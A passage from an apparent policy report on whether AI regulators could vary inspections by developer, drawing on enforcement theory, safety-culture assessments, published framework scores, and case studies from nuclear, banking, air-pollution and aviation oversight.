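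Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may not hold if companies differ and the regulator is unsure what compliance costs them. An AI regulator would probably be very unsure, since the main cost of a safety test may be a delayed launch, and only the developer knows how much a delay would cost.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a scheme that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves companies into the close group at random and lets them out only after they pass an inspection. In the example, it could move each company with probability 0.1 and stop inspecting the light group altogether. The company would behave exactly as before, and the regulator would make half as many inspections. So the regulator needs the fewest inspections to use the threat of close inspection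 when it picks companies for the close group at random and considers their conduct only in deciding when they leave.

Friesen also shows that dividing companies into two groups does not help a regulator that wants full compliance. A company that always complies pays 10 in either group, so being moved would not cost it more. In the example, the regulator could get full compliance by fining companies at least 100 for a first breach in the light group, but then it would not need the close group. If a safety test cost $10 million and inspectors caught one breach in ten, the fine would have to be at least $100 million, far above the maximum in the American state laws.

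The model's assumption that close watch costs a company nothing unless it breaks the rule may be too pessimistic for AI. Real inspections take up engineers' time and can delay a launch. If close watch alone cost the company more than about 55 a period, the company would comply all the time, even with no fine for a first breach. But the burden of supervision would then be the deterrent, so officials could punish a developer simply by deciding to watch it closely.

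Two-group inspection suits duties such as keeping good records or training staff, where each improvement helps a little and a lapse does limited damage. Partial compliance with such duties can still be useful, just as a fishing fleet that obeys its quota one year in six spares some fish. But complying one time in six is not enough for a duty whose breach could cause a catastrophe, such as testing a model before releasing its weights.

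### Conduct and culture as grounds for closer oversight

Inspectors might watch Birch more closely because it released a model in March without a required test, or because its managers seem to treat safety as a nuisance. The first reason concerns the company's conduct, or what it did, and the second concerns its culture, or what officials think it is like.

Oversight based on conduct is easier to defend in law than oversight based on culture. Birch can challenge the claim about March by producing the test results, and a court can check whether other companies that skipped the test were treated the same way. Birch also knows what it has to do to get lighter oversight back. If the regulator objects to its managers' attitude instead, Birch may not know what evidence would answer the objection, and it may worry that criticising the regulator will count against it.

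The two court rulings on Anthropic fit this distinction fairly well, although they concerned government purchasing and different statutes. The government lost in California, where its case amounted to distrust, and won in Washington, where it relied on how Anthropic had trained Claude. The Washington ruling also shows that a law about conduct can be broad enough to cover behaviour many people consider responsible.

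The enforcement pyramid depends on more than conduct, because how far officials go is largely determined by how well a company cooperates after a breach. Baldwin and Black report an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung that this can make penalties disproportionate to the harm. A cooperative company whose model helped attackers close a hospital might get advice, while an uncooperative one that filed a form late might get a fine. Lawmakers could prevent the worst mismatches by setting a range of penalties for each level of seriousness and letting cooperation affect only where in that range the penalty falls.

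Conduct has its own weaknesses as a guide. Serious breaches are rare, regulators miss many of them, and a careless company may avoid one for years by luck. An inspector who hears that Birch's testers are afraid to report bad results has learned something important, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A regulator would be foolish to ignore that evidence just because it would not stand up in court.

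The regulator can use such a suspicion to decide where to look, since it usually needs much less justification to ask questions than to impose a fine. If inspectors then found that Birch's managers had hidden a test result or punished an engineer for reporting a danger, they would have evidence of conduct. Lawmakers could list such acts in advance and specify the consequence of each and how long it lasts. American banking law similarly specifies what the deposit insurer must do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels.

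New developers have no record to judge. Light oversight would give their first release little scrutiny when their staff are least experienced. A regulator could instead watch every newcomer closely until the developer had passed, say, two inspections. The regulator could defend that rule in court without claiming to know anything about the developer's culture.

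## Can safety culture and maturity be measured?

If an inspector suspects that Birch's testers are afraid to report bad results, asking the chief executive won't settle the matter. Asking the testers may not either, because frightened people have good reason to say everything is fine. Nuclear specialists have worked on this problem since Chernobyl and have a fairly thorough method for describing an organisation's culture. It is much harder to turn that description into a score a regulator could use to decide which AI developers need less checking.

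### How assessors study a culture

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) explains how a nuclear organisation can examine its own culture. It combines five methods, each with different weaknesses. At Birch they might work like this:

| Method | What it could reveal at Birch | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether Birch wrote its safety plan for its own models or copied another company's | The company may have written the documents to satisfy outsiders |
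| Questionnaire | Whether engineers and managers describe the same company | Numbers look more precise than they are, and a response rate below 70% makes them less reliable |
| Observation | What happens in a release meeting when someone raises a problem | People behave differently when someone is watching |
| Focus group | Who goes quiet when a manager speaks | Group pressure or one dominant person can distort the discussion |
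| Interview | Why an engineer accepted a doubtful test result | The interviewer knows who is speaking, so people may be guarded |

A full assessment typically needs a team of eight to twelve people from different levels and departments, with at least one specialist in safety culture. The team interprets the results of each method separately before comparing them. Suppose 95% of Birch's staff say on a questionnaire that they would report a problem, but the company's log contains no reports for the past year, and several engineers in a focus group joke about what happened to the last person who complained. The team learns more from this mismatch than it could from the questionnaire alone. The team compares the culture with a standard for a good one only after describing it.

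Outside experts can use the same five methods. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, at least two specialists visit a nuclear organisation at its request for two to three weeks, and usually return 18 to 24 months later. An AI developer that released a major model every 110 days would release five or six in that time.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, tells assessors in its inspection manual to look for an organisation's norms, the mostly unwritten rules that may differ from its official policies. The manual also lists case studies as a method. Case studies would probably work well at an AI company, where an inspector could take one release and reconstruct who knew about each bad test result, when they found out and what they did.

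But the IAEA warns organisations not to treat the results as a "report card for comparison with others", because each culture is unique. It also wants staff to understand that the assessment is not an audit, because people become defensive when they expect to be faulted. A regulator deciding whether to inspect Alder or Birch needs to compare them, and staff who know their answers will be used for this will have less reason to be candid.

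Wasil and colleagues would still give such assessments a legal role. A developer trying to show that its risks are below the regulator's limits might have to present evidence of its safety culture or score highly enough on an assessment by independent experts. They use the IAEA's assessments as their example, but a pass mark would turn these into something close to the report card that the IAEA warns against. They do not specify the pass mark. The proposal's main advantage is that the developer has the burden of proof, so Birch would not benefit from an inconclusive assessment.

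### Maturity ladders and scales for AI

A maturity model condenses an assessment into a grade. The idea came from software engineering, according to the *Safety Culture ToolKit* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body. Software companies used five levels, from "initial" to "optimising", to judge how well they built and maintained their programs.

The best-known ladder for safety culture began with the American sociologist Ron Westrum, who sorted organisations by how they handle information. In a "pathological" organisation, managers punish people who bring bad news. In a "bureaucratic" one they tend to ignore them, and in a "generative" one they encourage them. The psychologist Patrick Hudson, who worked with the oil industry, developed this into five levels:

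1. **Pathological:** managers care mainly about not getting caught.
2. **Reactive:** the company takes safety seriously after an accident.
3. **Calculative:** it has a system for managing hazards and collects a lot of data.
4. **Proactive:** it looks for problems before they cause an accident.
5. **Generative:** safety is part of everyone's work, and people keep worrying about what they may have missed.

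A developer with a long safety framework, a risk committee and a dashboard of test results might only be at the third level of the ladder. The ladder is useful because it distinguishes having a safety system from using it to find problems.

Researchers have adapted the ladder to many workplaces. Filho, Andrade and Marinho (2010), in *A safety culture maturity model for petrochemical companies in Brazil*, designed a questionnaire about five aspects of safety to work out which of Hudson's levels a company had reached. *A Maturity Model for Resilient Safety Culture Development in Construction Companies* also has five levels, from pathological to generative, but bases its assessment on how companies prevent hazards, manage errors and stay alert to the unexpected. Filho and Waterson (2018), in *Maturity models and safety culture*, reviewed 41 publications and found that the use of such models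 had grown steadily.

The popularity of a maturity scale does not show that companies on a higher level have fewer accidents. A single grade can also hide a serious weakness. If Birch is generative (level five) about protecting its models from theft but pathological (level one) about testing them, its average is level three, the same as a company that is calculative about both.

"Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 and made public in 2022, is a scale specifically for projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It grades projects on trustworthy command, the ability to keep dangerous research secret, strong operational security, commitment to the common good, a habit of thinking hard about how an AI system's goals could go wrong,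 and sufficient resources. Each dimension has its own grades, starting at a token effort.

Yudkowsky's scale covers dangers that a nuclear questionnaire would miss, such as the leak of a dangerous research idea. But it records one expert's view of what a project would need, and nobody has shown that projects with higher grades cause less harm. It also rewards secrecy, so a project that publishes almost nothing might do well on it and badly on a scale that rewards openness.

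In the EU, Measure 8.3 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what could indicate one. An inspector could look for evidence of each:

| Indicator in the Code | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | Messages to staff, and whether staff can explain the framework themselves |
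| People can openly challenge decisions about risk | Minutes of release meetings, and interviews with those who objected |
| Risk assessors have enough independence, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | The questions, the response rate and the answers |
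| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | The log of reports and what followed each one |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The yearly notice |
| Nobody suffers retaliation for giving the authorities information about serious risks | Personnel records and interviews with former staff |

The indicators are only examples, and the Code sets no minimum result for any of them. A signatory could point to the yearly notice, which takes almost no effort to send and reveals very little about the company. The log of reports is much better evidence. Signatories must also keep records of their key decisions about risk so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code, and an inspector can compare these records with what managers say.

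### What the published scores of AI developers measure

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, divided into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Culture counts for a tenth of the governance score, or 2.5% of the total. The culture score is the average of three criteria, which cover the tone set by leaders, everyday risk culture and staff's freedom to speak up.

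| Company | Overall score | Culture | Tone from leaders | Everyday risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 63% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 58% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 47% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 37% | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 32% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
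| Meta | 21% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and trains models, got the highest mark for everyday risk culture, 75%, because its framework describes building risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. The scorers did not interview engineers or observe drills themselves. The same framework got 10% for speaking up, so even the culture described in the framework looks uneven.

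xAI came second for culture but last for risk treatment. It scored only 5% for risk treatment because its framework contained hardly any detail about its security and safeguards. Part of its credit for culture came from a statement that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Culture has such a low weight that raising xAI's culture score from 58% to 100% would add only about one percentage point to its overall score.

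One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the scores for consistency. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, which makes the scores easy to dispute. Phrases such as "we may consider" lowered a company's score. The scores are probably a reasonable guide to how much each framework promised.

Even a careful reader cannot tell from a framework whether anyone follows it, or whether following it would help. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work. Birch could gain marks for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it then hired knew nothing about AI.

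For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities. Perhaps the leaders could learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that developers behind the frontier can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Rankings also depend heavily on the evidence a scorer uses. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Both results could be fair, since a framework is only a small part of what a company does. A regulator that wanted to inspect the weaker company more often would have to choose which ranking to use.

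Even a good assessment can soon go out of date. Anthropic's score is based on the May 2025 version of its framework, but the next major version, in February 2026, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Between February and August 2025, xAI weakened a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, so Stelling and colleagues lowered its marks. A scorer can reread a changed document in a day, but repeating a culture assessment takes weeks.

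### Whether good scores predict safety

A test of culture is useful to a regulator if it predicts which companies will have safety problems. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the results of a staff survey at nearly all American nuclear power plants with the plants' performance. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves for the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Plants with better culture scores tended to do better on measures of safety taken around the same time, but there was less evidence that the scores predicted later performance.

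That difference matters because a regulator already has other ways to find out how a plant is doing now, and would use a culture score mainly to learn about problems that have not happened yet. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) are fairly optimistic about this use. They cite several studies linking better culture to better safety, and suggest that culture evaluations may give early warning.

In a 2010 meta-analysis they cite, Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies on injuries and safety climate, which is what workers think of how their workplace handles safety. Injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. This is not very surprising, since workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably give their managers lower marks. A bad score may therefore partly reflect an accident that the inspector already knows about,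 and an organisation may score well partly because it has been lucky.

Luck may make safety culture even harder to measure at AI companies. Factory workers see injuries, but a skipped safety test rarely does visible harm, so an engineer at Birch may honestly report that safety is excellent.

A real statistical link can also be too weak for decisions about individual companies. Suppose culture scores and true safety both follow a bell curve, and let *r* be the correlation between them, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The chance that a company's score puts it in the correct half of the industry is:

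1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

If safety culture scores have a correlation of 0.3 with safety outcomes, a score will correctly place a developer in the safer or less safe half about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 67%, and reaching 80% would require a correlation of about 0.81. A researcher comparing hundreds of factories could learn a lot from a correlation of 0.3, but a regulator with ten developers could easily inspect the wrong ones.

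It would also be hard to find out how well a test of safety culture works for AI companies. With only ten companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Catastrophes are too rare to measure safety by, so researchers would have to count smaller incidents. Companies with better cultures may report more of those, so even a valid test could appear to link good culture with more incidents.

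### A test that is right 80% of the time

Imagine a better instrument than any that researchers have validated for AI. Three of ten developers are weak, like Birch, and seven are sound, like Alder. The test passes 80% of sound developers and fails 80% of weak ones. On average, the results are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Seven sound developers | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Three weak developers | 0.6 | 2.4 |
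| Total | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Suppose three of ten developers have a weak safety culture, and a test classifies each developer correctly 80% of the time. On average, 6.2 developers pass, and 0.6 of those are weak. A developer that passes therefore has about a 10% chance of being weak, down from 30% before the test, so the result gives the regulator some information. But if the test's mistakes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three weak developers passes (1 − 0.8³).

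Now suppose the regulator relaxes its checks on every developer that passes. Let *S* be the saving per developer, and *H* the extra harm expected each year from checking one weak developer less closely. Assume relaxing the checks on sound developers does no harm. On average, the regulator saves 6.2*S* and adds 0.6*H* in harm, so relaxing the checks is worthwhile only if *H* is less than about ten times *S*.

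If lighter checks save $2 million a year per developer, the extra expected harm from a weak developer has to stay below about $21 million a year. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, that means raising the developer's yearly risk by less than about 0.2 percentage points. If close inspection had cut Birch's risk from 5% to 2.5%, as in the earlier example with ten developers, ending it would add $250 million a year in expected harm, about twelve times the limit.

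The same test is much better suited to adding checks. Suppose the regulator keeps its normal checks for everyone and spends an extra $2 million a year on each developer that fails. On average, 3.8 developers fail, of which 2.4 are weak and 1.4 are sound. The extra spending is worthwhile if it prevents more than about $3.2 million of expected harm per weak developer checked. The sound developers face unnecessary inspections, but this is usually far less harmful than missing a danger.

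The case for relaxing checks depends greatly on how accurate the test is:

| How often the test is right | Weak share of those that pass | Chance that at least one weak developer passes | Relaxing pays if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 30% | 88% | 3.3 × *S* |
| 60% | 22% | 78% | 4.5 × *S* |
| 80% | 10% | 49% | 10 × *S* |
| 90% | 5% | 27% | 22 × *S* |
| 95% | 2% | 14% | 45 × *S* |

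Even at 95%, relaxing checks that prevent a catastrophe might not be worth the risk. Relaxing requirements makes more sense where a weak developer could do little extra harm, such as in how often it has to send in routine paperwork.

### Coached staff and official dissenters

The example assumes that developers don't prepare for the test. If passing brings lighter inspections, Birch's managers have a reason to hold a meeting the week before and explain what a bad result would mean for everyone's workload. This could influence the answers without anyone being asked to lie. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in them, and those who expect to make a lot of money if the next model launches on time may answer generously when asked whether managers "usually" listen.

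Coaching does the most damage when weak developers use it, since sound ones would mostly pass anyway. If it raised weak developers' chance of passing from 20% to 50%, they would make up 21% of those that pass instead of 10%. Relaxing checks would then be worthwhile only if the extra harm from doing so for a weak developer was less than about 4.7 times the saving. A test that was right 60% of the time would give roughly the same result without coaching.

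Kroll and colleagues object more fundamentally that "a safety culture is not an instrument to be deployed". They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system that a company can install. A culture grows out of an organisation's history and who has power over whom. A company can copy the visible practices of a safe organisation without acquiring the habits that made them work.

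For example, a company that needs to show that staff can challenge decisions might appoint an official critic. Kroll and colleagues describe experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or other group members saw it as a formality. A critic without independence, information or influence can make a release meeting look rigorous without changing its outcome, and an observer who visited once might rate the company well for it.

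Real dissent can also fail to change a decision. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, several engineers repeatedly warned that launching in such cold weather raised the risk of failure. Pressure at NASA and its contractor meant the launch went ahead anyway. A survey asking those engineers whether they could raise concerns might have produced fairly positive answers, because they had raised them. To reveal the problem, the survey would also have had to ask whether a concern had ever stopped a launch.

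Assessors can make coaching harder by choosing questions and interviewees at short notice, comparing the survey with what they observe, and talking to former staff. Former staff have less to lose, unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Of the twelve frameworks, only Anthropic's includes a promise not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, according to Stelling and colleagues.

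### Checking behaviour and records instead

Supporters of tailored oversight can reply that a regulator can assess what Birch's managers do without knowing what they believe. It can find out how long they took to act on a bad test result, whether anyone with the power to stop a release has ever used it, and whether the company changed a test after failing it. These actions leave records, which are harder to manipulate than survey answers.

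The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows what an inspector might find. Kroll and colleagues recount that a stress test by the bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would sharply reduce the value of its bonds. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, and losses from selling bonds set off the run that brought the bank down. An inspector who compared the old and new assumptions could have asked why the bank had changed the model instead of reducing the risk. At an AI company, the equivalent would be raising a danger threshold just after a model crosses it.

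Under the IAEA's advice on reviewing documents, assessors also examine the backlog of procedures that need revision, the safety budget, how quickly the organisation responds to safety concerns, and whether its investigations of past problems look beyond the immediate cause. An AI regulator could ask several developers for the same information and compare their answers, although a company with more complex models may have good reasons for responding to concerns more slowly.

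Records like these exist only if the company makes them. Software tools automatically save every change to a program, but according to Kroll and colleagues, companies mostly record decisions about changing goals and requirements in an improvised way, if at all. They recommend traceability, the ability to follow a feature of a system back to the decision that produced it. An inspector could then start with a safeguard that Birch removed and find out who approved the change and what evidence they had.

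Large technology companies already have a model for measuring safety culture in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. If a service exceeds that "error budget", new features have to wait until it becomes reliable again. Senior managers can often override the rule, but companies deliberately foster a culture that makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. If AI developers made the same arrangement for safety tests, a regulator could count the overrides and read the reviews. Frequent overrides would cast doubt on a manager's claim that safety comes first.

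The comparison is imperfect because customers notice when a website fails, so a technology company usually has its own reasons to prevent failures and may adopt an error budget voluntarily. Nobody may notice a dangerous ability in a model for months, so the regulator would probably have to require the rule.

Inspectors can also create an event instead of waiting for one. Some software companies deliberately break part of a live service to see how well it recovers, a practice called chaos engineering. A regulator could similarly slip a model with a known dangerous ability into Birch's testing queue, in a secure environment. If the testers miss it, Birch has a problem with its tests, but if they find it and their manager tells them to keep quiet, the inspector has direct evidence of a problem with its culture. The exercise would have to be a surprise, and staff might start to recognise it after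 a few attempts.

Records and exercises also have blind spots. A company that expects inspectors to read its messages may discuss bad news only in person. An empty log of safety reports can mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report it, so inspectors still have to talk to the people who could have filed reports. A regulator that rewards a full log may get dozens of trivial reports, and Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant and incorrect documents can be worse than none.

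## What happened when other industries varied oversight by company

Regulators in other industries have long watched some companies more closely than others, without a perfect measure of culture. The American nuclear regulator, Australia's bank regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have added checks or penalties for companies that perform badly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and, in a separate programme, the EPA have tried reducing checks on companies they trusted.

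### Nuclear plants and the Action Matrix

The NRC places every operating American reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The column depends on what inspectors find and on indicators that companies report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC gives each result a colour for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. Where possible, it bases the colour on how much a fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White means an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000, and red means an increase of more than one in 10,000.

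NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the current columns:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does | How safety culture comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white problems that the company found itself | Normal inspections | Inspectors look for patterns in their findings |
| 2 | Other white results | An extra inspection reviews the company's account of the causes | As in column 1 |
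| 3 | One yellow result | A larger inspection also checks how far the problem extends | The company must consider whether its culture contributed, and the NRC may request an independent assessment if the company missed this |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | A much broader inspection, written commitments and possibly an order to shut down | An outside team assesses the culture, and the NRC assesses it too or validates the team's work |
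| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | An order to shut down | As in column 4 |

A plant stays in its column until it passes the extra inspection, even if its indicators have returned to green. After a plant leaves column 4, the NRC can continue some additional oversight for up to two years.

In the first four columns, a plant's culture alone cannot move it to a worse column or earn it fewer inspections. The NRC mostly considers culture when investigating why something went wrong, but it also looks for patterns in inspectors' findings. Inspectors note when a finding reflects how people work, how the plant finds and fixes problems, or whether staff feel free to raise concerns. Twenty findings in a year about how people work, or twelve about finding and fixing problems, count as a theme. One finding about staff's freedom to raise concerns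 can be enough if it affected several people. If a theme persists, the NRC opens a formal issue and may eventually ask the company to have its culture assessed.

The NRC strengthened the role of culture in 2006, after a serious failure of the original scheme. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The plant's indicators had all been green, and a scheme that adds checks after bad results gives no protection when those results go unnoticed.

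At an Arizona plant, the scheme worked more as its designers intended. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, describes the case in a brief on the scheme's first decade (UCS, 2011). When the plant's results first declined, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. Extra inspections then found several more events of the kind the owner had called isolated. As the plant slid through columns 3 and 4, the owner replaced its senior managers. But some reactors spent most of the decade under extra oversight. One at Oconee in South Carolina was outside column 1 for 67.5% of the quarters, so either the NRC was good at identifying a persistently weak plant or its extra inspections were slow to help.

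The Action Matrix's effect on safety is hard to measure because every operating plant came under it, leaving no comparison group. The NRC reports that the industry's performance has clearly improved since the scheme began in 2000, but better equipment and pressure from other plant owners may explain some of the improvement.

The scheme at least limits officials' discretion. The NRC counts 23 departures from the matrix since 2000, each approved by its most senior staff official. In 2015, for example, that official let the Monticello plant in Minnesota move to column 2 instead of column 4. The manual no longer allows such a change of column, though the NRC can still depart from the usual response if it publishes its reasons.

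### The 2026 changes to nuclear oversight

In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved two changes to the columns (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). If a company finds a white problem itself, the problem no longer counts against it, although inspectors still follow it up. This gives companies less reason to hide their problems. Several white results also no longer put a company in column 3. This second change seems harder to justify, because a series of small failures is often the best early evidence that a company's habits are poor.

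Then in March the commissioners voted to cut normal inspections for every plant. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the vote, changes from 2025, and proposed cuts to security inspections together reduce normal inspection hours by 38%. The agency cites 25 years of safe operation, new technology, and directions from Congress and the president. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance and the agency is moving resources from oversight to licensing.

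These cuts could make it harder to spot patterns in a plant's culture, because the search for them depends on counting findings. If a plant would have had 24 findings about how people work, and inspectors now document 38% fewer, it would have about 15. That is below the threshold of 20, even though nobody at the plant had changed their behaviour. The commissioners have asked staff to reconsider the thresholds. The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of its changes by December 2028, so for now nobody knows whether the lighter inspections will catch a declining plant in time.

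### Australian banks and the price of a poor risk culture

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has gone further than the NRC by attaching a financial consequence to a judgement about culture. In 2017, after a series of incidents at Commonwealth Bank, it appointed a three-person panel to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. According to APRA's (2018) summary, the panel found that the bank's financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". It found complacency, slow reactions to risk and a workplace so collegial that people had too few chances for constructive criticism. It also found that the bank's system for managing operational risk worked better on paper than in practice.

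APRA responded by adding A$1 billion to Commonwealth Bank's minimum capital. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and it usually costs a bank more than deposits or borrowing. The bank still owned the money, so the add-on wasn't a fine. Risk.net reported in *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on* that it raised the bank's requirements by as much as an extra A$12.5 billion in risk-weighted assets would have. Risk-weighted assets are loans and other assets, counted according to their riskiness.

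The bank also gave APRA an enforceable undertaking to carry out a repair plan, and an independent reviewer reported on its progress every quarter. APRA halved the add-on after its own checks supported the reviewer's finding of significant progress (APRA, 2020). It removed the rest once the bank had finished the plan and APRA was satisfied that the improvements would last (APRA, 2022). The process took almost four and a half years.

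In 2018, ANZ, another large Australian bank, assessed its own management of non-financial risk and found weaknesses. APRA imposed a A$500 million capital add-on the next year, but the weaknesses remained in 2024, when APRA added A$250 million after problems with staff conduct emerged in the bank's trading business. APRA (2025) raised the total to A$1 billion. ANZ had to give a court-enforceable undertaking, find the root causes, and tie senior managers' pay to the repairs. APRA's chair said he was not prepared to wait for a serious problem before acting.

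The outcome at ANZ is still uncertain. Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026) judged the work to be on track in April but at an early stage. ANZ had submitted only two of 151 planned activities for sign-off. An earlier expert had found a "good news culture" and projects that staff completed mechanically without lasting results. ANZ could easily have treated its new plan the same way, so Promontory wants the bank to test whether risks have fallen, not just whether staff have finished each task.

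The add-on may be too small to change much. ANZ (2025) estimated that the latest A$250 million affected its core capital ratio by 0.05 percentage points, which implies roughly 0.2 points for the full A$1 billion. Morningstar DBRS (2026), a credit-rating agency, called the financial impact manageable and reported a ratio of 12.4% in March 2026, against a minimum of 10.25%. If A$1 billion of shareholders' money costs five percentage points a year more than borrowing, the add-on costs ANZ about A$50 million a year, compared with the A$3.65 billion it made in six months.

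Commonwealth Bank had a public inquiry and an enforceable plan from the start, whereas ANZ had a capital add-on for six years before it gave its undertaking. This suggests that the inquiry and the plan mattered more than the capital add-on. But two banks are a small sample, and the evidence of success at Commonwealth Bank is mainly the judgement of its regulator and a reviewer the bank appointed.

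APRA also uses capital add-ons for specific failures, which are easier to prove than a poor culture. It imposed an add-on of A$50 million on ING's Australian bank, which had overstated its liquidity for years (Martin, 2026, *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures*). Two months later, it added A$100 million to Macquarie's existing A$500 million add-on because the group had understated part of its capital requirement since 2019 (Martin, 2026, *Macquarie faces $100m overlay after capital miscalculation breach*).

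### Rising penalties for air pollution

The best statistical evidence on stricter treatment of repeat offenders comes from air pollution regulation in the United States. The EPA and state agencies treat most violators fairly mildly but can label a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections and larger fines until it has resolved every outstanding violation. This closely resembles the two-group scheme in Harrington's theoretical model.

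Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this approach achieves. Their data, which the working-paper version (2018) describes in detail, covered 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. The averages for each quarter were:

| | In compliance | Ordinary violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
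| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

These averages can't show whether the tougher treatment works, because high priority violators may simply be worse plants. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which the manager of a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution controls. Investing costs money now but makes the plant more likely to return to compliance and avoid future inspections and fines. They estimated these costs from plants' past behaviour. For most plants, investing was as burdensome as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. In a simpler version of the model, being a high priority violator was equivalent to an extra fine of $10,900 every quarter.

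They then simulated a system in which ordinary and high priority violators paid the same fines. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep pollution damage at its existing level, fines had to rise by 519%. With flat fines, a plant has less to lose by putting off repairs, so many more plants become high priority violators. In the working paper, whose overall estimates are slightly different, the share of plants that were high priority violators rose from 1.3% to 30.1%, and inspections more than doubled because these plants are inspected so often.

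When the researchers made the fines rise even faster, by doubling them for high priority violators, pollution damage fell by less than 3%.

This is good evidence that escalation can make limited penalties go further, but the exact figures depend heavily on the model. When the model assumed that every plant had the same costs, flat fines raised the share of high priority violators only to 4.8%. These results come from simulations, as the EPA did not test flat fines on a group of plants. The simulations changed the penalties but kept the inspection policy for each kind of violator the same, so they don't show how much the extra inspections achieved.

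Escalation also works partly by treating the first offence leniently, so that a company has more to lose from the next. This suits air pollution, where harm builds up gradually, better than it suits duties whose first breach could be disastrous.

### Boeing's power to approve its own work

The FAA has long let private experts do some of its certification work, partly because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets selected Boeing employees make certain findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, and they work alongside the engineers whose designs they check. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 employees did this work, supervised by a few dozen FAA staff.

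The FAA can retain oversight of the parts of a project that concern it most and delegate more to the manufacturer as it gains confidence. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. During development, Boeing made a new flight-control system much more powerful. A single faulty sensor could cause the system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Key FAA engineers later told the inspector general that they hadn't known about the change.

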